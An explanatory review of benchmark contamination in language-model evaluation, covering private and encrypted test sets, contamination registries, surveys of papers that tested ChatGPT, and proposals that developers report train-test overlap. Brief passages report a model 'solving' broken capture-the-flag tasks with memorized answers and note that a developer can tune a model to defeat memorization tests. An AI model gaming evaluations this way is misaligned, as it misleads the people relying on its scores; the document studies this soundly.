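*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure cloud environment, where the outside evaluators cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see their questions. This replaces a company's promise not to train on the questions with a technical barrier, but readers still have to trust that the evaluators' questions are sound. According to Angulo and colleagues, a private test set deals with only one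 of five types of contamination, and it does not stop a model from looking up answers during the test.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, withholds less information. Nusrat published 600 practice items and the programs that generate the questions and grade the answers, but kept secret the key that determines the 1,200 test items. Nusrat also published a cryptographic hash of the test items, a kind of fingerprint that would no longer match if the items changed. If the test leaks, a new key can be used to generate another test. This approach is close to the templates that Jacovi and colleagues suggested.

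Other researchers can look for mistakes in the public programs without seeing the test. Nusrat found two mistakes after testing the models. Some questions about radiation shielding departed from the official guidance or left a point unspecified. The four best models had only nine answers marked wrong between them, and four of those nine answers followed the guidance. But publishing the programs also lets developers generate any number of practice questions, which makes it easier to tune a model to the benchmark.

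### Tests that a model cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but not usefully train on. The method relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text.

A Transformer passes each token of a question through a stack of layers. At each layer, it calculates two lists of numbers for the token, a key and a value, and saves them in a "KV cache" for use with later tokens. Once it has processed the question, the model can produce an answer without the text, using only this cache and the last token's state at the next-to-last layer, which is another list of numbers.

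Ordinary training does need the text. The developer adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

which means making each token *x*ₜ more probable given the tokens before it. Nobody can calculate this for a question without its tokens. Benchmark creators would therefore run every question through a chosen "anchor" model and publish the cache, the final state and the correct answer, but not the question.

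For this to work, recovering the question must be impractical, the model must answer about as well from the cache as from the text, and evaluators must be able to convert the cache for other models. All three are uncertain:

- Attacks have already recovered text from the caches of models with an older type of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. They work much less well on many newer models. A simpler attack might be to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question.
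- Converting a cache can introduce errors. The method proposed for the near term also uses the weights of both models, so only the developer of a closed model could do the conversion.
- Outsiders cannot read the questions, which brings back the trust problem of private tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking that the anchor model does equally well with the text and the cache.

The files are large. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with the strongest compression Al-Lawati and colleagues consider. The format is also a poor fit for conversations and agent tasks, where each step depends on what the model did before. It remains a proposal, and Al-Lawati and colleagues call on other researchers to develop and test it.

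### What benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do

Recent benchmarks follow the 2023 advice only in part:

| Benchmark | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | Some tasks come from private code | The public tasks come from code changes that are already online |
| *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), office and coding tasks | Rewritten requests, regular new versions, optional canary strings | Models may have seen the original code, and developers can train on released tasks |
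| M-GATE (2026) | Private items | Some companies receive them without a promise not to train on them |
| MedPhysBench (2026) | Secret key, canary string in every item | Every company whose model takes the test receives the questions |

These are only four examples, but they suggest that benchmark creators are more willing to withhold or mark their data than to refuse to test closed models. Encryption does not seem to be routine either, since OpenAI was still urging people to password-protect public test data in February 2026. Avoiding public sources has had mixed success. OpenAI still found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but they were fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete official solution.

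## A public registry of contamination cases and flags on published papers

Encryption and private test sets cannot protect benchmarks that have been on the web for years. Sainz and colleagues warned in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that abandoning every dataset with public test answers would leave many language tasks without a benchmark. They proposed a public registry of which models have seen which benchmarks, with the evidence for each case. They also proposed that conferences flag published papers whose conclusions depend on a contaminated test.

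Evidence of contamination was scattered in 2023. That March, for instance, the engineer Horace He posted on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none out of ten recent ones. A researcher about to test GPT-4 on programming could easily have missed the post.

### Three kinds of contamination and their verdicts

Sainz and colleagues distinguish three kinds of contamination by what the model saw. How contamination affects a published result depends on the kind and, if labels leaked, on which part of the dataset they came from.

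| What the model saw | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines: the instructions for the people who labelled the data | ACE05, a licensed dataset whose guidelines are public | Take it into account, especially for zero-shot and few-shot results |
| Raw text: the texts before anyone labelled them | MultiCoNER 2, which uses text from Wikipedia | Take it into account, especially if a program produced the labels |
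| Annotations: labels of the training or development set | GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data | Zero-shot and few-shot claims are invalid, but comparisons with models developed on the same data are fair |
| Annotations: labels of the test set | A full copy of a benchmark on a code-sharing site | The whole experiment is invalid |

Guidelines can help a model because they contain detailed rules, such as whether a nationality counts as a name, and worked examples. Raw text can also reveal part of an answer. For example, MultiCoNER 2 asks models to find names, and its labels come partly from Wikipedia links. A model trained on Wikipedia pages with their link markup has already seen where many of those names begin and end.

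Later experiments, such as the translation study by Kocyigit and colleagues, support treating leaked labels as more serious than leaked text. But the rule on test labels is probably too absolute, since a few copies of a test set barely helped the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. The rule also sets no minimum, so a single leaked label would invalidate an experiment with thousands of items.

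Sainz and colleagues do suggest ways to measure the extent of a leak, without saying how the verdict should depend on it. If the training data is public, they would report the percentage of the benchmark that occurs in it. For closed models, they adapt a definition of memorization. An item is "extractable" if the model writes it out when given the *k* items that come just before it in the dataset, and

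degree of contamination = extractable items ÷ all items in the dataset

For example, with *k* = 5, a tester would paste in items 1 to 5 and check whether the model continues with item 6.

### The CoNLL-2003 case

The paper's main example is CoNLL-2003, a set of news reports in which models have to find names and classify them as people, organizations, locations or miscellaneous. The team had first described the case in a June 2023 blog post, *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, for which Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first items of the training set. ChatGPT returned the opening sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", followed by the reporter's name and the line "BRUSSELS 1996-08-22". It also labelled every name as the dataset does, with "EU" as an organization and "German" as miscellaneous.

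The later paper showed that the programming models WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot could reproduce the same lines. Sainz and colleagues were not surprised, since people had uploaded the dataset to GitHub several times and all three models had trained on material from there.

No model could deduce a reporter's name and a date, so these outputs are good evidence that the models had seen the opening, but weaker evidence that they had seen the rest of the dataset. According to the blog post, a search of ROOTS, the public training data of the open model BLOOM, found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 and its labels. A model trained on ROOTS might therefore recite the opening without having seen the rest.

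The blog post also makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT could generate the development and test sets, including labelling mistakes such as "China" marked as a person. Copied mistakes are especially convincing evidence of contamination, because a model labelling the text afresh would be unlikely to make them. But the post and the paper print only lines from the training set.

The verdict depends on which labels ChatGPT was trained on. If it was trained on the test labels, all its results on CoNLL-2003 are invalid. If it was trained on only the training labels, the zero-shot and few-shot claims are still invalid, and those were the claims in question. In a quick web search, the team found three papers that had tested ChatGPT or Codex, an OpenAI programming model, on CoNLL-2003 with few or no examples. ChatGPT scored almost 9 F1 points higher in the second paper, from May 2023, than in the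 first, from February, and the team did not know why.

One of the three, *CodeIE*, had been accepted at ACL 2023. It compared Codex with GPT-3 and concluded that code models are better at extracting information from text when they have only a few examples. But Codex had probably seen more of GitHub than GPT-3 had, and so perhaps more copies of CoNLL-2003. If contamination alone gave Codex its advantage, the paper's conclusion would be wrong. Sainz and colleagues said that their evidence cast doubt on such papers, but they showed no output from GPT-3 or Codex. The closest model they tested was Copilot, which GitHub originally built on Codex.

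### Four demands

Sainz and colleagues ended with four requests to the field:

1. Develop automatic or semi-automatic tools to detect when a model has seen a benchmark.
2. Build a registry of contamination cases that includes the evidence.
3. Encourage authors to use these tools to avoid contaminated experiments as far as possible.
4. Deal with contamination in peer review, and flag published papers with the evidence and an explanation of how it affects their conclusions.

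The blog post had gone further, with advice that the later paper does not repeat. It recommended that researchers stop using models with undocumented training data in scientific papers until there was proof that the models were uncontaminated. It also advised program committees, which choose the papers for a conference, to be cautious about accepting experiments with such models. Outsiders can hardly ever prove that a closed model is uncontaminated, so the advice would in effect have kept ChatGPT out of NLP papers.

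### The LM Contamination Index

The team started the registry itself. HiTZ's *LM Contamination Index* is a manually compiled table published by HiTZ, the language technology centre at the University of the Basque Country where most of the team worked. It gives each dataset one of three labels:

- **Contaminated:** the dataset is in the training data, or the model can generate items from it.
- **Suspicious:** the model knows details such as the dataset's format or its document numbers, but there is no clear evidence that it has seen the items.
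- **Clean:** nothing the model generates resembles the dataset.

For the first version, the team gave ChatGPT the same prompt for nine datasets, changing only the dataset name, the split (training, development or test) and the format. ChatGPT generated accurate items from SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test) and MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another). For ACE05, it produced the right format and plausible document numbers but invented the example.

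A model can learn a dataset's format from papers, guidelines and programs that load the dataset, so the blog post goes too far in treating knowledge of the format as proof that the model saw the dataset in training. "Suspicious" is a better label for the ACE05 result.

The team behind a public contamination index could not test every model on every dataset, so it invited others to contribute. In the index's public repository, *lm contamination*, the team acknowledges that the index is incomplete and asks researchers to run their own small contamination test regardless.

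### The CONDA shared task

The larger registry came out of the 1st Workshop on Data Contamination, CONDA (2024), held that August at the ACL conference in Thailand. Four of its seven organizers had written *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, and two others, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. The workshop received 16 papers and accepted 13, according to its proceedings, CONDA's *The First Data Contamination Workshop* (2024).

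Alongside the papers, the organizers ran a shared task, open to anyone, in which participants added contamination cases to a public database on Hugging Face. According to CONDA's call, each report had to name an evaluation dataset and the training corpus or model concerned, and give evidence. Participants submitted reports as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared file that its owners can discuss, accept or reject. The organizers reviewed the evidence, and contributors became co-authors of a paper summarizing the results. The deadline was July 1, 2024.

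The call allowed cases in which a training corpus contains the dataset and cases in which a model behaves as if it has seen the dataset. The resulting paper, *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), similarly divides the published evidence into "data-based" work, which searches the training data, and "model-based" work, which draws conclusions from a model's outputs or probabilities. Model-based tests were often the only option for closed models, though their reliability is a separate problem.

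The organizers also welcomed reports of no contamination, which needed the same details and went through the same review. These reports let users distinguish a dataset that passed a check from one that nobody had checked.

The report's totals are inconsistent. Its abstract gives 566 entries, 91 contaminated sources and 23 contributors, but the body gives 432 cases of contamination and 144 of no contamination, which add up to 576. The body also gives 42 sources and 91 datasets, so the abstract probably calls the datasets "sources" by mistake. By either total, about a quarter of the entries report no contamination.

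### What became of the registry

The database appears to have stopped growing around the time of the workshop. The page for CONDA's *Data-Contamination-Database* listed 29 pull requests and discussions in both July 2024 and August 2025. By the later date, nobody had changed the file of cases for over a year. At least one of the 29, *test* by the user davidstap, was apparently only a trial. It is unclear whether anyone has maintained the database in 2026.

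CONDA does not seem to have taken place again. In November 2026, the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, still listed only the 2024 edition under *Data Contamination Workshop (CONDA)*. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* has not had much visible influence on other research. By July 2026, the citation index Scopus had recorded 10 citations of it.

Researchers continued to discuss the subject at broader workshops. *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization* (L2M2), planned for ACL 2025 in Vienna, included memorized test data, privacy and copyright among its topics. A 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made contamination of public benchmarks one of its three themes.

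The lack of new entries is understandable. Contributors to the shared task had a deadline and became co-authors of a paper, while later contributors would have had to do the same work without that reward. A registry maintained by hand would also have needed a steady supply of volunteers to keep up with new models and benchmarks.

Software can do part of this work. Xu and colleagues, whose search of web text appears earlier, released Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table that gives the share of "dirty" items for 24 benchmarks in eight collections of text. Anyone can submit another benchmark through a form, and the system searches the collections for it. Some of the results changed greatly from one monthly web crawl to the next:

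| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | April 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl | June 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

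The jump for GSM8K probably means the May crawl picked up a few pages containing most of the problems. A registry entry that names "a web crawl" as contaminated is therefore of little use unless it gives the month.

An automated system still needs maintenance. The system's creators promised to add new crawls regularly, but in August 2026 the latest crawl in the table was still from June 2025. The system also covers only public collections of text, so it cannot show whether a closed model was trained on any of them.

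### Flags on published papers

The registry did not meet the fourth demand. Its entries link a model or corpus to a dataset, but not to the papers that tested that model on that dataset. To flag a paper, someone would have to find it, check that it used the same version of the model and the same part of the dataset, and decide whether its conclusion still holds.

The last step needs the most judgement. Suppose a model had seen the training labels of CoNLL-2003 but not the test labels. By the verdicts above, a paper claiming that the model can find names without examples would need a flag. A paper comparing the model with systems that had all trained on those labels would be making a fair comparison. The registry entry would be the same in both cases, which is presumably why Sainz and colleagues wanted each flag to explain how the contamination affects the paper's conclusions.

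Closed models make the check harder because companies update and withdraw them. The unexplained 9-point rise in ChatGPT's score within three months shows how much a result can depend on the model version or the prompting. Evidence from a later version may not apply to the version the paper tested. If the company has withdrawn that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

Conferences would also need a procedure for flagging papers after publication. Reviewers can ask about contamination before a paper is published, but evidence that the authors could not have known about may appear only later. A flag in such a case should not imply misconduct. The ACL Anthology already accepts corrections to published papers, so it could in principle carry these flags.

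CONDA's call for papers invited work on policies for publication venues and on tracing earlier results to contamination. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 papers presented was mainly about publication policy. It is unclear whether any conference or journal has since flagged or corrected a paper because of contamination.

### Objections to the registry

The registry covers only a small part of what researchers need to know. Its 42 sources and 91 datasets form 3,822 possible pairs, and its entries would cover only about 15% of them even if each concerned a different pair. If nobody has updated the registry since mid-2024, it also contains no model released after that. A newer model may still be contaminated through training on a listed model's output.

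The report acknowledges that its coverage is partial and that its evidence is barely comparable across entries. Developers' own overlap figures are also hard to compare because each company chose its own matching rule. CONDA's organizers noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed definition of contamination and no standard method for preventing results on contaminated benchmarks.

People can also dispute whether an entry is right. A model may reproduce the beginning of a dataset because its training data included a tutorial that quotes it, or reproduce the format because its training data included the guidelines. Treating such output as proof of contamination could lead researchers to reject a sound result. The shared task offered some protection, since the organizers checked each report and anyone could open a public discussion. But reviewers cannot settle a case about a closed model if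 the only evidence is a few lines of output.

Even a correct entry shows only that a model was exposed to the evaluation data, and exposure does not always raise a score. Researchers can therefore use a registry to decide which results to examine, but an entry alone should not be enough to reject a paper.

The most serious risk is that readers will assume a model is clean because the registry has no entry for it. A missing entry usually means only that nobody has submitted a report. Entries for clean datasets reduce this confusion, but they are only as reliable as the checks used to produce them. A text search misses reworded items, and a model that does not recite a dataset may still have trained on it. Sainz and colleagues suggested that such a model might have no advantage on the test, but they called this speculation.

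A low figure for a web crawl can be misleading, so a clean entry in the table of web crawls cannot replace a check of the data that a particular model trained on. SWE-bench was almost absent from all eight collections, at 0.2% or less, yet the three leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, which is drawn from it. HumanEval was also nearly absent, at no more than 0.6%, although OpenAI had found far more overlap in GPT-4's training data. The searches used different rules, and developers also train on code repositories and other material outside these crawls.

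## A review of papers that tested ChatGPT, and the practices it recommended

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and estimated how many benchmark items researchers had sent to the company in a form it could train on. A registry of contamination cases, by contrast, depends on somebody finding traces of a benchmark in a model or its training data. The review also checked whether the papers compared the models fairly and gave enough detail for others to repeat the experiments.

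### Why prompts can be useful training data

Balloccu and colleagues warn that indirect data leaking, which happens through users' input, can affect even benchmarks that researchers often consider safe, such as those with restricted access.

The leaked copies are also harder to filter out than copies on the web, because researchers surround the items with instructions, cut them short, or reword them to test whether the model still performs well.

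Evaluation prompts may also be more useful for training than ordinary text, even without the correct answers. Each one contains a test item and an explanation of the task, such as "Does the first sentence imply the second?" Balloccu and colleagues cite research in which further training on text from a field made models better at tasks in that field. They also cite Shi and Lipani, who found in 2023 that tuning a model on such text with instructions added improved its performance, even without correct answers.

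This argument is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has measured the effect of chat logs on ChatGPT. The translation experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since training on only the source sentences had small and inconsistent effects. But translation may be a special case, because a source sentence reveals little about the exact wording of its reference translation.

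Some researchers sent ChatGPT the answers, either by putting labelled items into few-shot prompts or by giving it the reference answer and asking it to grade another text. Balloccu and colleagues consider this the worst kind of leak.

### How the team identified leaks

The team followed a review procedure from medicine. It searched academic databases and conference proceedings for work from late November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to early October 2023. It included preprints and papers from fields such as healthcare and psychology, because data can leak regardless of where the results are published. The search produced 255 papers. The team then excluded opinion pieces and papers without a real evaluation. That left 212 papers, 70 of them peer-reviewed and 142 preprints.

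No paper could show what OpenAI had trained on, so the team relied on the company's data policy, which allowed training on chats from the ChatGPT website but not on data sent through the API, the interface that programs use. The team therefore counted a paper as leaking data if its authors had used the website. Users could opt out of training, but the team found no sign that any of the authors had.

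By this rule, 90 of the 212 papers (42%) leaked data. Most date from before March 1, 2023, when OpenAI released the ChatGPT API. The number then fell quickly, but some researchers were still using the website that September. Many said they did so because it was free. Others may not have known about the policy or considered it a problem.

### What the 4.7 million samples represent

For the 90 papers, researchers sent ChatGPT an estimated 4,714,753 benchmark items from 263 datasets. For just over half of the datasets (142), they sent more than 95% of the items in the part they used. This included nearly all of the test sets of SAMSum, which tests summaries of chats, and MultiWOZ 2.4, which tests dialogue systems. Some of the datasets were new and unpublished, so OpenAI may be the only organization besides their creators that has them.

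The total depends on several assumptions:

- If a paper did not mention sampling, the team assumed that its authors had used the whole dataset. If it did not name a split, the team treated the dataset as undivided.
- Seven papers gave no number of items. The team wrote to their authors, and counted the full split in the two cases where nobody replied.
- If several papers used different amounts of one dataset, the team assumed that the largest leak contained the smaller ones. This applied to only 18 datasets, and adding the leaks together gave almost the same total.

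Programmers soon wrote unofficial tools that sent prompts through the ChatGPT website automatically, and many of the papers mention using them. Typing in whole datasets by hand would probably have been impractical, since the datasets average about 18,000 items.

About 94% of the samples came from datasets that the team treated as undivided. Only 5.6%, or roughly 264,000 items, came from data that the papers identified as test or development sets. If the team wrongly counted a few very large datasets as complete, the total could be much too high, so the count of 90 papers is more reliable than the count of samples.

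The team also missed some leaks. Researchers may have tried out prompts on the website before running the reported experiment through the API, and some experiments never led to a paper. The total leaves out API data, which OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on until March 2023.

The survey mainly measured exposure. OpenAI said it might train on these conversations, but nobody has shown which ones it used or whether any score rose as a result. The team planned to test this in later work.

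### Unequal comparisons and missing details

The other problems the team recorded would make many of the results hard to trust even without contamination. The shares below are calculated from the survey's counts.

| Problem | Preprints (142) | Peer-reviewed papers (70) | All (212) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison with an open model or a method without a language model | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| Comparison on different samples | 38% | 49% | 42% |
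| No model version or dates of the experiment | 77% | 59% | 71% |
| No working repository of code or data | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| No prompts | 12% | 4% | 9% |

Only 23 of the 212 papers compared ChatGPT with another system on the same items. Usually, the papers tested ChatGPT on a random sample and the other systems on the entire benchmark. The survey classed every such comparison as unfair. This is too strict if the sample is large, because several hundred randomly chosen items give a fair though less precise estimate.

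Many papers tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 items. With 10 items, ChatGPT would need to lead by more than 30 percentage points before the difference was statistically significant. Suppose another model gets 50% on the full benchmark and ChatGPT gets 8 out of 10 on the sample. A model whose true accuracy is 50% would score at least 8 out of 10 about 5.5% of the time by luck. Hardly any of the papers did a statistical analysis, and many stated the size of the full benchmark prominently but put the sample size in a footnote or appendix.

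Peer review made little difference to most of these problems. Published papers were more likely to state the model version, but they were no more likely to provide code and more often made unequal comparisons.

### The recommended practices

Balloccu and colleagues recommend six practices for researchers who evaluate closed models:

1. Read the company's current data policy and choose a form of access that does not leak data. This would have prevented the later leaks, when the API was available and OpenAI no longer trained on API data. Earlier researchers would have had to opt out or wait.
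2. Interpret the results with caution, because contamination may explain an impressive zero-shot score. This would not have stopped any leaks, but it would have prevented some exaggerated claims.
3. Use open models where possible. This would have avoided both the leaks and the problem of companies changing or withdrawing a model. It overlaps with Jacovi and colleagues' rule against services that offer no way to exclude test data from training.
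4. Run every system on the same items, even when sampling to save money, and do not copy scores from earlier papers. This would have corrected the 88 unequal comparisons, and adding a baseline would have helped the 101 papers that had none.
5. Publish the prompts and how they came about, the model version, the dates of the experiment, the settings and the sampled data. Other researchers could then have tried to repeat the 150 experiments whose model version is unknown.
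6. Report any indirect leak. The team set up a public list for this purpose. A report cannot undo a leak, but it lets others choose a different dataset or treat their results with more care.

A researcher who needs a closed model can at least explain the choice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) observes that papers often do not examine or document this choice.

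Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, gave shorter advice in a March 2024 blog post, *I’m very worried about data contamination*. He told students to use test data that is not on the internet, check whether the model has memorized it, avoid exposing it to models, and be honest about contamination in their papers. For example, a system that writes sports reports could be tested on school matches that no journalist has covered. Checking for memorization can show that a model has memorized data that seemed private, or that it fails to reproduce data that had supposedly leaked.

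Reiter shared Jacovi and colleagues' worry that one careless researcher can spoil a test set for everyone else. He also distinguished the share of papers that leak data from the share whose results are wrong. He suspected that wrong results were a huge problem too, but knew of no good figures on them.

### What companies may train on in 2026

Training on conversations has become normal for consumer chatbots. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect them to improve models. The rules depend on the type of account:

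| Company | May train on | Does not train on by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT accounts, unless the user opts out | API, ChatGPT Edu, Business and Enterprise |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, if the user allows it | API, Claude for Work and Claude for Education |
| Google | Unpaid use of the Gemini API | Paid use of the Gemini API |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | Copilot Business and Enterprise |

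OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a policy page updated in March 2026, makes the same basic division that Balloccu and colleagues used. The *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* adds the exclusion for ChatGPT Edu, which matters to researchers whose university provides it.

However, using the API no longer guarantees that test data won't leak. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that an organization can choose to share its API traffic with OpenAI. In return, some organizations get up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Those that share evaluation data get up to seven free evaluation runs a week. Only the organization's owner can change these settings, so a researcher on a shared account may be leaking test data without knowing it.

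In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users for permission to train on their chats. If a user agrees, the company keeps the data for five years (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the policy as a change of default, because Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on.

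According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, even when a user has opted out of training, the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules. It may also train on conversations that users submit with the feedback buttons. A researcher who submits a benchmark of harmful requests through a consumer account could therefore leak it even after opting out.

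Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* exclude prompts from product improvement only on the paid service. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a page that tracks the terms, still showed this distinction in May 2026. GitHub adopted the current rule for its programming assistant on April 24, 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

GitHub also offers some evidence that user data is valuable for training. After it added data from Microsoft employees' use of Copilot to the model's training, programmers accepted more of the model's suggestions in several languages. This doesn't show whether user data raises benchmark scores.

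These rules make a survey like the one from 2024 harder to repeat. In 2024, knowing whether a paper used the website or the API was enough to classify it. In 2026, a ChatGPT Edu user on the website may be safe while a Gemini user on the free API is not, so authors would have to state their plan and data settings.

### Whether practice has improved

Software engineering has the clearest figures over time. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) examined 177 papers with language model experiments from ICSE, the field's leading conference.

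| Share of papers that | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss contamination | 18.8% | 25.5% | 42.2% |
| Report the settings for generating outputs | 31.2% | 49.1% | 57.8% |
| Compare with a method without a language model | 84.4% | 65.5% | 56.7% |
| Use only commercial models | 12.5% | 23.6% | 26.7% |

Authors became more open about contamination and settings but made comparisons with simpler methods less often. Some of those who discussed contamination only named it as a risk, while others used data from after the model's training cutoff or altered the test items. Only three of the 177 papers made contamination or memorization their main subject.

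Papers continued to report model versions poorly. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, found that only 16% of 286 papers published since 2022 gave the exact version, although 92% named the model. About 70% gave the prompts word for word. The 16% is not directly comparable with the 29% in the earlier survey, because Korn and colleagues required a specific release, while Balloccu and colleagues also accepted the dates of the experiment.

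A study is hard to repeat when its model version is unreported or no longer available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes attempts to repeat software engineering studies. One study had not given the exact version of GPT-4, and another had relied mostly on an OpenAI model that was since retired. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 640 papers and found modest recent improvements, but the badges that conferences award for shared materials did not reliably mean that the code would run.

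Security research had similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers themselves discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. Data leakage and unclear model versions each affected more than a fifth of the papers. The reviewers often had to judge how likely leakage was, for instance when a dataset was online before the model's training cutoff.

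Evertz and colleagues also measured how much a leak could raise scores. Adding 20% of the test data to a model's tuning data raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion. They deliberately tuned the model on test items, so the effect of a company training on scattered chat logs could be much smaller.

None of these later surveys counted how many test items researchers sent to services that may train on them, and most cover software engineering or security rather than NLP. It is therefore unknown whether indirect leaks have become rarer since 2023.

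## The proposal that developers report train-test overlap

Researchers can report which model they tested and how, but only the developer of a closed model knows what it was trained on. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that any developer who publishes a score on a public test set should also release the training data or publish statistics on how much of the test set appears in that data. The Stanford University team first circulated the paper in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

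Zhang and colleagues compare reporting train-test overlap to publishing a confidence interval, a range that expresses the uncertainty of an estimate. Statisticians choose which quantities to estimate. Similarly, developers would choose their benchmarks and how to measure overlap, but would report an overlap figure for each benchmark.

The comparison is imperfect because a confidence interval is in the same units as the estimate, so a reader can see how far off the estimate might be. An overlap figure gives only the share of leaked items, the *c* in the inflation formula *c* × (*L* − *U*). In the worked example near the start, inflation at 40% overlap was 19 points in one case and zero in another. To judge a score, readers also need the model's accuracy on the clean subset, which Zhang and colleagues do not require developers to report.

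### Codeforces and other disputed results

Zhang and colleagues' main example is Horace He's Codeforces test, described earlier, in which GPT-4 solved all ten old problems and none of the recent ones. They say OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination.

Ten problems of each kind are enough to rule out luck. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the 10 problems GPT-4 solved out of 20 would be exactly the old ones is about 1 in 185,000. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that would hardly explain a drop from ten to zero. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar result, in which GPT-4 easily solved problems from contests held before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones. The researchers concluded that it had probably trained on a 2021 snapshot of the site.

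In a second example, Anthropic reported a breakthrough in 2025 on "capture the flag" tasks, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The research organization Transluce found that Claude 3.5 "solved" some broken tasks by giving memorized answers.

Zhang and colleagues believe that overlap statistics would have exposed the problem in both cases. The Codeforces case only weakly supports this, because OpenAI had already claimed to find no contamination. If required to publish a figure, it might have reported zero overlap alongside the score.

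The argument for reporting overlap is stronger when nobody can settle an accusation of cheating. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its model o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Outsiders could test the model's outputs for signs of memorization, but such tests are uncertain, and a developer can tune a model to defeat them. If OpenAI published an overlap figure and the method used to calculate it, both sides would at least have a specific claim to debate.

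### The survey of 30 models

The team examined models from 30 developers to find out what developers already disclosed. It started with a Stanford leaderboard for MMLU and added other influential models. For each developer, it chose the latest flagship model with benchmark results published before September 1, 2024. It then read the papers, technical reports and company web pages, and searched them for terms such as "contamination", "overlap" and "gram".

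A model passed if it met either of two conditions:

- The training data was public, so that anyone could measure the overlap.
- The developer gave specific overlap figures for public benchmarks on which it reported scores, and clearly described its method. Filtering test items out of the training data counted as an overlap of zero.

Nine of the 30 models passed. Four had open training data: Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, RedPajama-INCITE from Together AI and StarCoder 2 from the BigCode project. For the other five, the developers had published statistics on train-test overlap. Of the 21 models that failed, 20, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2 and Microsoft's Phi 3, had no published analysis. The other was Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which Google had described its method in too little detail.

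The team gave every developer whose model had failed a chance to respond. Three of the nine passes rest partly on information that developers then supplied. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, ran the team's script on its training data. Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report, and Apple specified which benchmarks it had filtered out. Evidently, these companies were able to report overlap but had lacked a reason to do so.

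| Model | Benchmarks covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6 of the 8 public test sets with reported scores | Three random 50-character samples per item |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 15 | Share of tokens in matching 8-grams, with a separate threshold for each benchmark |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 8 of 14 | Any matching 13-gram |
| Palmyra X V3 (Writer) | 27, with some overlap on 13 | The Stanford team's n-gram script |
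| Apple Intelligence (Apple) | 24, with training data filtered against 12 | Removal of documents that share runs of 4 to 13 tokens with a test |

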